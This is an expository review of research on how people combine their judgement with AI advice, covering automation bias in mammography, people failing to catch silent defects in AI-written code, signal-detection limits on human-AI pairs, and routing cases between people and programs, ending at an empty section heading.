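In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

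| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the system's suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists may have had too little confidence in themselves to reject its suggestions. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, they rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

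Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these differences may partly reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. They therefore don't measure the harm done by wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also points out that the experiment used no real AI system, so it measured how radiologists respond to what they think is AI.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a real AI product. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged. For the cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

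This apparent omission effect is large, but the readers also recalled fewer of the healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged. They correctly cleared 39% of these women, up from 21%, whereas following the program should have led them to recall more. Readers would recall fewer women in both groups if they had become stricter in general about whom to recall. All ten readers assessed the cases without AI first, and no group assessed them twice without it, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from the program.

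The program's scores offer another explanation. The program marked any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, its three marks had scores of only 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked that mammogram without AI, but only two did with it. They may have taken the low scores as reassurance, which would mean they were still following the program.

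Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. When the program had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze on the image 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. The attention account predicts a drop, but one of about 6% seems too small to explain why detection fell by nearly half, unless the missing glances were the ones that would have found the cancer.

Looking where a program directs can also help. In a 2025 study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast, as AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports. They also read the mammograms more accurately, according to a press release from RSNA, a society of radiologists.

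People sometimes abandon a correct answer that they have already worked out, which is hard to explain by inattention or a wish to save effort. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong grade before making their own decision, they went along with it 36% of the time. When they saw it after judging the mammogram themselves, they switched from a correct grade to the wrong one 34% of the time.

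The second figure is stronger evidence, because a radiologist who saw the AI's grade first might have made the same mistake alone. Doctors can also keep their own reading but defer to the AI on how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation published in October 2026, trainee radiologists received misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

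Switching to the machine's answer is sometimes the right choice, though. Suppose a radiologist is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and a program on 90%, and their errors are independent. The program will be right and the radiologist wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse will happen in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. When they disagree, the program is therefore right 18 times out of 26, or 69% of the time. A radiologist with no other information should defer to the program, and will then accept all of its wrong answers.

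Skitka's students had no such excuse, because their gauges were always right. Radiologists have no perfect gauge, so researchers can show that they defer too much only by counting both the errors the advice prevents and those it causes, with advice that is wrong about as often as the real program's. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set in the 2023 experiment and at least that share in Pesapane's, which may be far more than in practice.

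It is also unclear how well experience protects people from accepting a machine's wrong answer. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine doctors looked at brain scans on which AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced doctors rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced doctors rated 63% as normal both times. Each group had only three doctors, so the study cannot prove that experts are immune, and the mammogram experiments suggest that they are not.

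### When people ignore good advice

People also reject machine advice that would have helped them, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for doctors who could use a language model and 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had no access to it.

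The doctors gained almost nothing from a tool that outperformed them. Some may have read its answer and dismissed it, while others may never have received good advice because they didn't ask it the right question.

Past experience can make people sceptical. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* reports a senior radiologist's comment that many colleagues had had bad experiences with older detection software and might therefore distrust AI.

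Frequent false alarms can make people distrust a machine, and they are hard to avoid when dangerous events are rare. If 1 event in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm goes off for 99% of dangerous events and 1% of safe ones, only about 1 in 11 of its alarms will be correct. People who learn this may respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

But frequent false warnings don't always lead people to ignore real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 real-world warnings that aircraft were getting too close, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored real ones or responded later. They often acted before the warning came. Controllers can see the aircraft for themselves, so they may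 be able to dismiss false warnings without missing real ones. Someone who couldn't check the danger independently would find that much harder.

Automation bias is hard to treat because training that makes radiologists suspicious of a program might help them reject its errors but also lead them to reject some of its correct findings. A service that tests its staff only with wrong advice would miss this harm.

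### Checks that could not find the error

People may also accept a wrong answer because they checked it badly. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each used an AI coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a visible failure, which made a set of automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

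One task was to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, and the silent defect was that the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. But testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the balance should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them and handed over faulty code in the other 43:

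| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its work | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

Most of these people had made some effort to check, but they usually got the same reassuring result whether or not the code was faulty. They were reassured anyway, and in 79% of the tasks where they missed or failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. By design, half of the agent's first drafts that passed the automatic checks were wrong, though the participants had no way of knowing that.

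These results may explain why the "Verify" prompts didn't help Skitka's students. People who are told to check may still not know what to look for. In the scan service, someone who checked only the patches the program marked would never find a tumour it had left unmarked.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not, but the longer time includes the repair.

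Effort also played some part. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth much checking. Professional developers might check code more carefully if they had to maintain it, though they would also have far more of it to read. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed one 75% of the time and another only 8% of the time, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

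Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and participants more often recognised it when they saw it. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people had tasks in the second order, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

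## How good can a person and a machine be together, and how close do they come?

To measure how much missed errors and misplaced trust reduce performance, researchers need to know how well the person and the machine could have done together. Signal detection theory gives an upper limit for any two judges. A less demanding standard is complementarity, which means that the pair does better than either does alone.

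### The best possible combination

Suppose a radiologist and a program each score every scan for how suspicious it looks. Healthy scans average 0 on both scales, while scans with cancer average *d*₁ on the radiologist's scale and *d*₂ on the program's. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 1, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the sensitivities (*d′*) of the radiologist and the program. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the radiologist is no more likely to score a healthy scan too high when the program does.

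The service multiplies each judge's score by a weight, *w*₁ or *w*₂, and adds the two. Scans with cancer now score *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ higher than healthy ones on average. Independent errors partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²). Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the sensitivity of the pair:

$$d_{\text{pair}} = \frac{w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2}{\sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2}}$$

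This is highest when each judge's weight is proportional to their sensitivity. Putting *w*₁ = *d*₁ and *w*₂ = *d*₂ into the formula gives the ceiling:

$$d_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2}$$

If the radiologist's sensitivity is 1.0 and the program's is 2.0, the best they can do together is √5, or about 2.24. If half of the scans show cancer and the judges favor neither answer, the radiologist alone is right 69% of the time, the program 84%, and the two together about 87%. Over 1,000 scans, the program would make about 159 errors alone and 132 with the radiologist's help.

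The gain is small because the formula squares the sensitivities, so the program contributes four times as much as the radiologist. Two judges who each had a sensitivity of 2.0 would have a combined sensitivity of 2.83, which corresponds to 92% accuracy.

The exact weights matter less. With equal weights, the radiologist and the program would still reach a sensitivity of 2.12 together. But if one judge's sensitivity is less than about 41% of the other's, equal weights make the pair worse than the better judge alone. With a radiologist whose sensitivity is 0.5, the pair would reach only 1.77, compared with 2.0 for the program alone.

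Two judges who look at the same image rarely make independent errors, since a blurred scan can mislead both. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the ceiling becomes

$$d_{\text{pair}} = \sqrt{\frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

In the example, a correlation of 0.25 cuts the ceiling to 2.07. At 0.5 it is 2.00, and the radiologist adds nothing. (Above 0.5 the formula shows a gain again, but only by counting the radiologist's suspicion as evidence against cancer, which no service is likely to try.)

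The gain also shrinks if the program only says yes or no, because the radiologist can't tell whether it was nearly certain or almost undecided. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar for the best anyone can do with such advice:

$$d_{\text{pair}} \approx \sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 0.3\, d_1 d_2}$$

| How the two combine | Sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
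| Radiologist alone | 1.00 | 69% |
| Program alone | 2.00 | 84% |
| Scores, independent errors, best weights | 2.24 | 87% |
| Scores, independent errors, equal weights | 2.12 | 86% |
| Yes-or-no advice, independent errors | 2.10 | 85% |
| Scores, errors with a correlation of 0.25 | 2.07 | 85% |
| Scores, errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 2.00 | 84% |

If the radiologist also gives only a yes or a no, combining the two brings no gain, because the best rule is always to follow the program. Meyer (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, concluded that combining a person with a yes-or-no aid often adds little to what the better of the two could do alone. A service may therefore see little benefit from such an aid even if its staff use it perfectly.

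### Setting an alarm for the pair

In cockpits, power plants and automated factories, a person often looks only when an alarm goes off. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold to get the best balance of detections and false alarms from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods (1985) showed in *Systems with Human Monitors* that this threshold is not the best one for the alarm and the person together.

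An example from the scan service shows why. The program has a sensitivity of 2.0 and reads 10,000 scans, 100 of which show cancer. A radiologist reads only the scans it flags, and among these recognises 80% of the cancers and wrongly recalls 5% of the healthy patients. A missed cancer counts as a loss of 20 units and an unnecessary recall as a loss of 1.

| Program's threshold | Cancers flagged | Healthy scans flagged | Cost if the service recalls everyone flagged | Cost if a radiologist checks them first |
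|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 225 | 1,225 | 1,211 |
| Medium | 84 | 1,571 | 1,891 | 739 |
| Loose | 93 | 3,055 | 3,195 | 673 |

Without a radiologist, the strict threshold is the best of the three because nobody removes the program's false alarms. It becomes the worst when a radiologist is added, because the radiologist can dismiss false alarms but can't find a cancer that the program didn't flag. Even a perfect radiologist would find only 50 cancers with this threshold.

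The table leaves out the time spent reading scans. If we subtract 0.1 units for each reading, the medium threshold becomes the best, because the loose one nearly doubles the number of scans to read. Sorkin and Woods argued that designers could greatly improve such systems by setting the alarm with the operator's workload in mind.

A loose threshold also makes cancer rarer among the scans the radiologist reads. About 18% of flagged scans show cancer at the strict threshold, but only 3% do at the loose one. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the radiologist may no longer catch 80% of the cancers in flagged scans. The service would have to test several thresholds with real readers to find the best one.

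### People with an aid that is right 93% of the time

In other systems, the person examines every item but sees the machine's answer first. Robinson and Sorkin described how to use such advice in their contingent criterion model of 1985. If the machine says yes, the person should require less evidence than usual to say yes, and if it says no, they should require more. How much the criterion should shift depends on how reliable the machine is. If signals and non-signals are equally common and the machine is right 93% of the time, a signal is about 13 times as likely as no signal when the machine says yes. The person should then say yes unless their own evidence favours no by more than 13 to 1.

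Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to this ideal. In three experiments, 113 people recruited at an Australian university judged whether images made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was only about 52 to 48, so the task was hard. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid, after practising both. They knew the aid was right 93% of the time and found out after every image whether their answer was correct.

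People were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with the aid, but they would have done better by copying the aid's answers. Their unaided sensitivity averaged about 2, and the aid's was 3. A person of average sensitivity who combined their own judgment ideally with the aid's could have reached about 3.6, or 96% accuracy.

Bartlett and McCarley compared people's sensitivity with what seven ways of combining the two judgements would have achieved:

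| Way of combining the judgements | Predicted sensitivity minus actual |
|---|---|
| Weigh both judges' evidence by their sensitivity | +1.00 |
| Weigh both judges' evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion by the ideal amount after the aid's answer | +0.69 |
| Say no only if both judges say no | +0.46 |
| Always follow the better judge | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | +0.11 |
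| Settle disagreements by tossing a coin | −0.27 |

People did better than they would have by tossing a coin, and about as well as if they had followed the aid in a random 93% of disagreements. Designers could use this random rule to forecast roughly how well people will do with an aid. But it doesn't describe what people did, because their answers matched the aid's much less closely than they would have under the rule.

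The contingent criterion model fits better if people shift their criterion only about half as far as they should. A rival model, in which each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements however strong their own evidence, fits equally well. But it fits only if those shares are spread evenly across people, from never to always, which Bartlett and McCarley find less plausible than nearly everyone shifting their criterion too little. Researchers could test the two models by checking whether people overrule the aid more often when they are confident.

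In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. People seem to have ignored this number, though it should have helped them a lot. Their sensitivity rose by 0.48 and 0.58 with the number and by 0.55 without it. They didn't need to calculate the ideal weights to benefit, since equal weights would have been almost as good. They could also have followed the aid when its number was high and trusted themselves otherwise. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that they were saving effort.

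People sometimes do heed a machine's confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The better the confidence separated them, the more often a person working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and that person alone. Perhaps people pay more attention to a machine's low confidence when the machine is often wrong.

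In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 people did a detection task with and without an aid. The more useful the aid was, the less efficiently they used it. People may find it easier to work with each other than with a machine. McCarley (2020) found that pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid did.

### Do pairs beat their better member?

Sorting coloured dots gives people no chance to use knowledge that the machine lacks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

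Each result is given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = +0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07). An organisation interested only in the scores would on average have done better to use only the better of the two.

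The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = +0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one paper that used the same experimental design for both. The last column below, which is not from their analysis, shows how often at least one of the pair would have been right if their errors were independent.

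| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People seem to have chosen well between their own answer and the AI's with the birds, but with the reviews they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems the researchers examined.

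But the reversal could occur even if people had no such judgement and simply favoured their own opinion. Suppose they always give their own evidence twice the weight of the machine's. If the person's sensitivity is 2.0 and the machine's is 1.0, those weights are ideal and the pair reaches 2.24, which is better than the person alone. If the sensitivities are swapped, the same weights give the pair only 1.79, which is worse than the machine alone.

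The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than their better member when they chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27). When they created something, such as a text or an image, they did slightly better (*g* = +0.19), but this gain was based on only 34 results and was not statistically significant. Having the AI explain its answers or state its confidence made no significant difference on average.

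The scan service can't use these averages to decide whether its own radiologists should work with its program, because results varied enormously between experiments. Average accuracy may also be the wrong goal. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping a person involved can be worthwhile if that person prevents a few very serious errors, even if the pair makes more errors overall.

### Feedback and newer AI

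The experiments in the 2024 analysis are now old, and the later ones looked less discouraging than the earlier ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) blame the design of the experiments. Their paper, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, which first appeared in December 2025, re-examines the 74 papers behind the analysis to see what participants had a chance to learn. Participants typically made about 30 judgements in one session, without practice and without ever finding out whether they were right, so they could hardly learn when to trust the AI. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers.

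| What people received | Number of results | Pair compared with its better member (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

Berger and colleagues think that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the right answers. This is plausible, since an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the AI is right. But most of the intervals are wide, and none of the experiments compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways.

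Bartlett and McCarley's participants received feedback after every image and still did worse than their aid, so feedback alone isn't enough. It is also hard to provide in practice, because a screening service may not learn for years that a patient it sent home had cancer.

The original team has since repeated its analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight unusual experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20.

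Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so it's impossible to tell from most of them whether the person added anything. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI system checked 30 papers at each stage and agreed with 90% of the first decisions about which papers to consider and 83% of the final decisions about which to include. It found no wrong numbers among the results it checked.

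The 2024 analysis found that people who were better than the AI gained from working with it, but this may not hold for generative AI. In the newer analysis, such people did not clearly do better with the AI than alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though this is only a correlation.

Some pairs do better than either member does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, with recommendations from a conventional algorithm. Those who also saw a language model's suggestions scored 0.534 on average. Neither people without the language model nor the language model without people scored more than 0.484, so the pair did about 10% better.

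### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

The meta-analyses show that pairs often fall short, but they don't show what people do wrong. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to find out. In it, 227 professional radiologists examined chest X-rays from past patients and estimated the probability of various conditions. Sometimes they also saw a program's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many assessed the same patients with and without the program's estimates, so the researchers could see how those estimates changed the radiologists' judgments.

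The program was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but was never given a clinical history. The researchers judged answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. This is a weaker standard than a biopsy, but many chest conditions have no definitive test, and the main results held under several other standards.

The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a judge rates a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The program scored 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the program's estimates and a radiologist's would have scored 0.88. On the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, that is a modest rise in sensitivity, from about 1.5 to 1.7.

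On average, the radiologists were no more accurate with the program's help, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to its own. This shift helped when the program predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and hurt when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. By contrast, seeing the clinical history, which the program lacked, reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

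Agarwal and colleagues explain the result with a model of how people revise their estimates. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times \text{program's evidence} + d \times \text{radiologist's own log-odds}$$

Someone who used the information perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1, and would count the program's evidence only for what it added to their own reading. The radiologists gave the program's evidence a weight of only 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own reading. They also treated the program's estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

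Radiologists who give the program's estimates too little weight waste information, but they still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Underweighting therefore can't explain why seeing the estimates sometimes made radiologists worse. Treating the estimates as independent can make them worse.

Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50% chance that this patient has the condition, while the program's estimate is 30%. Because 30% is well above the usual 10%, the radiologist takes it as further evidence of disease. Given full weight, that evidence would raise the radiologist's estimate from 50% to 79%. Given a weight of 0.26, it still raises the estimate to 59%. But the program's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, so the right estimate may well be below 50%.

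The radiologists' estimates showed this pattern. When the program gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they tended to raise their estimates, although ideal use of the information would have lowered them. The researchers considered whether radiologists might be reluctant to rule out a disease, perhaps for fear of being sued, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists did lower their estimates when the program was confident that nothing was wrong.

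Simply advising radiologists to trust the program more is therefore rather risky. In the example, that advice would push the radiologist from 59% towards 79%, further from the right answer. Training would also have to teach radiologists to ask whether the program had detected anything they hadn't.

Of the radiologists, 48% improved with the program. Greater experience or accuracy didn't reliably predict who improved, which casts doubt on the idea that people who are good at a task know when to trust AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more.

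Other research supports parts of this account. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave too little weight to AI advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that accurate advice can make decisions worse when people misjudge how much it overlaps with what they already know. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) works out when a pair gains, loses or should leave the task to the AI alone, depending on the AI's ability and the overlap. The last two papers present models, so a service would have to measure the overlap between its own staff and program to use them.

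Agarwal and colleagues recommend routing most cases to either a radiologist or the program until radiologists learn to combine the evidence better. Another option is to change the program. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI could work better with a person if it used information the person didn't have.

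By the formulas above, a radiologist with a sensitivity of 1.0 and a program with a sensitivity of 2.0 reach only 2.0 together if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If the program instead has a sensitivity of 1.8 and its errors are independent of the radiologist's, the pair reaches 2.06. The difference is tiny if the radiologist combines the evidence perfectly. It could be larger if the radiologist treats every program's errors as independent of their own, because that assumption is correct only for the second program.

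## Which cases should the machine decide, and which should go to a person?

Routing gives each item to either the person or the machine, so nobody has to combine two judgements. A radiologist who never sees the program's estimate can't count the same evidence twice. But the service has to choose whether the radiologist or the program judges each scan before anyone knows the right answer.

### The routing rule

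Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that comparing the average accuracy of people and algorithms doesn't settle what to automate, because a designer also has to choose which cases the algorithm gets. That choice depends on how likely each of them is to be wrong about the case at hand. Let *p*<sub>H</sub> be the person's chance of being right about an item, *p*<sub>M</sub> the machine's chance, and *c* the cost of the person's time as a share of the cost of an error. The item should go to the person when

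$$p_H - c > p_M.$$

If a wrong answer costs 200 units and a reading costs 2, *c* is 0.01, or one percentage point. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give the same rule without the cost of time. (If some errors do more harm than others, as missed cancers do, the service can compare the expected harm instead.)

The table applies the rule to three kinds of scan, with invented numbers.

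| Scan | Program right | Radiologist right | Gain from using the radiologist, less one point for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 98% | 97% | −2 points |
| Patient with scars from surgery | 88% | 96% | +7 points |
| Badly blurred image | 60% | 58% | −3 points |

Only the patients with scars should go to the radiologist. The program does worst on the blurred images, but the radiologist does no better on them, and a new scan would probably help more than a second opinion.

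### Confidence thresholds and learning to defer

Nobody knows these probabilities for a new scan. The simplest substitute is a confidence threshold. The machine decides the items on which its confidence exceeds the threshold, and people decide the rest. The confidence can be a number that a language model gives when asked how sure it is. Researchers can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives its most common answer, a measure called self-consistency.

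A threshold on the machine's confidence does not account for the person's chance of being right. In the example above, it would send the blurred images to the person first. Some systems compare the machine's confidence with the person's, but then a person has to judge every item, so routing saves no labour.

Learning to defer, which *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces to Madras and colleagues, takes the person's likely performance into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train two models on past cases, using the right answers and samples of an expert's decisions. A classifier predicts the answer, and a rejector decides whether to use that prediction or hand the case to the expert. In training, the system is penalised for the classifier's mistake if it keeps a case and for the expert's mistake if it hands the case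 over. It can therefore learn to keep a hard case when the expert usually gets such cases wrong too. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes this method from systems that decline to act when their confidence is low and don't model how well the expert would do.

Nalisnick and colleagues work out a limit of this approach mathematically. The rejector must predict on which cases the person will do better than the machine, though it doesn't need complete information about the person. The more finely the person's skill varies from case to case, the more information the rejector needs. If it could predict the person's judgement in full detail, the service might no longer need the person.

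Assigning cases is harder when the person has information that the system lacks. Suppose radiologists are right about 95% of a certain kind of scan when they have the patient's earlier scan for comparison, and 65% when they don't. Half of the patients have an earlier scan, so the radiologists average 80%, while the program is right 85% of the time. A router that uses only the new image will give all of these scans to the program. A router that also had a record of which patients had an earlier scan would send those patients to the radiologists and the rest to the program, and reach 90%.

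In this example the service could solve the problem by giving the router data on which patients have earlier scans. That is harder when the person's advantage comes from something nobody records, such as a conversation with the patient. Combining the person's judgement with the machine's avoids this problem, because the person's answer already reflects the extra information.

### Calibrated confidence can be useless

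A program's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the program is right. When a calibrated program reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration alone isn't enough to route cases between the program and a person. A program that is right on 84% of scans and reports 84% confidence for every scan is perfectly calibrated, but a confidence threshold would send either all of the scans to a radiologist or none.

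A router needs confidence that is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of this, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A common way to calibrate a program is to fit a curve that converts its raw scores into realistic probabilities. If the curve always rises, it keeps the items in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

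*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) routed questions from eight existing tests between GPT-5-mini and people without special expertise. On the three tests of spotting deception, every measure of the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Even where low confidence identifies the machine's likely errors, people may not do any better. On the 122 test questions that Xu and colleagues selected for low confidence, the model was right 37.7% of the time and people only 28.4%. Across all 952 test questions, the best routing method raised accuracy from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limited how much routing could help. The study was too small to show whether such a slight gain was real.

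### Routing in fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users, and asked people and an AI system whether each sentence was accurate. They used the majority vote of three raters specially trained in fact-checking as the correct answer.

The AI system split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence on each, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1. A group of 475 people recruited online checked the sentences without AI help. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, and the majority vote counted as the human answer.

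The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the human majority was right on 80.6%. The researchers then gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

(The figures in the first row follow from the other two. An appendix to the paper gives the human majority 84.7% overall rather than 80.6%. In that case people were right on about 87% of the first group, still less often than the AI.)

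With the AI deciding the first group and people the second, the overall accuracy is

$$\frac{1{,}638 \times 0.924 + 280 \times 0.713}{1{,}918} \approx 89.3\%.$$

Routing therefore cut the number of errors from about 236 to 206. Routing helped because the AI's accuracy fell by 32 points between the two groups, while people's fell by only 11. If the doubtful sentences had been as hard for people as for the AI, routing would not have reduced errors.

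People had to judge only 15% of the sentences, but those 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings, at 5.5 each. The raters averaged about 25 ratings an hour, so each additional right answer took roughly two hours of paid work. By the routing rule, this is justified only if avoiding a wrong verdict is worth more than two hours of a rater's time. One rating per sentence would be much cheaper, but individual raters were less accurate than the majority.

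Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to make a method look better than it is. This probably matters little here, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. When people with more practice rated the same sentences in a later round, the original threshold gave 90.3%, which confirms the result with new ratings but not with new sentences.

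### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

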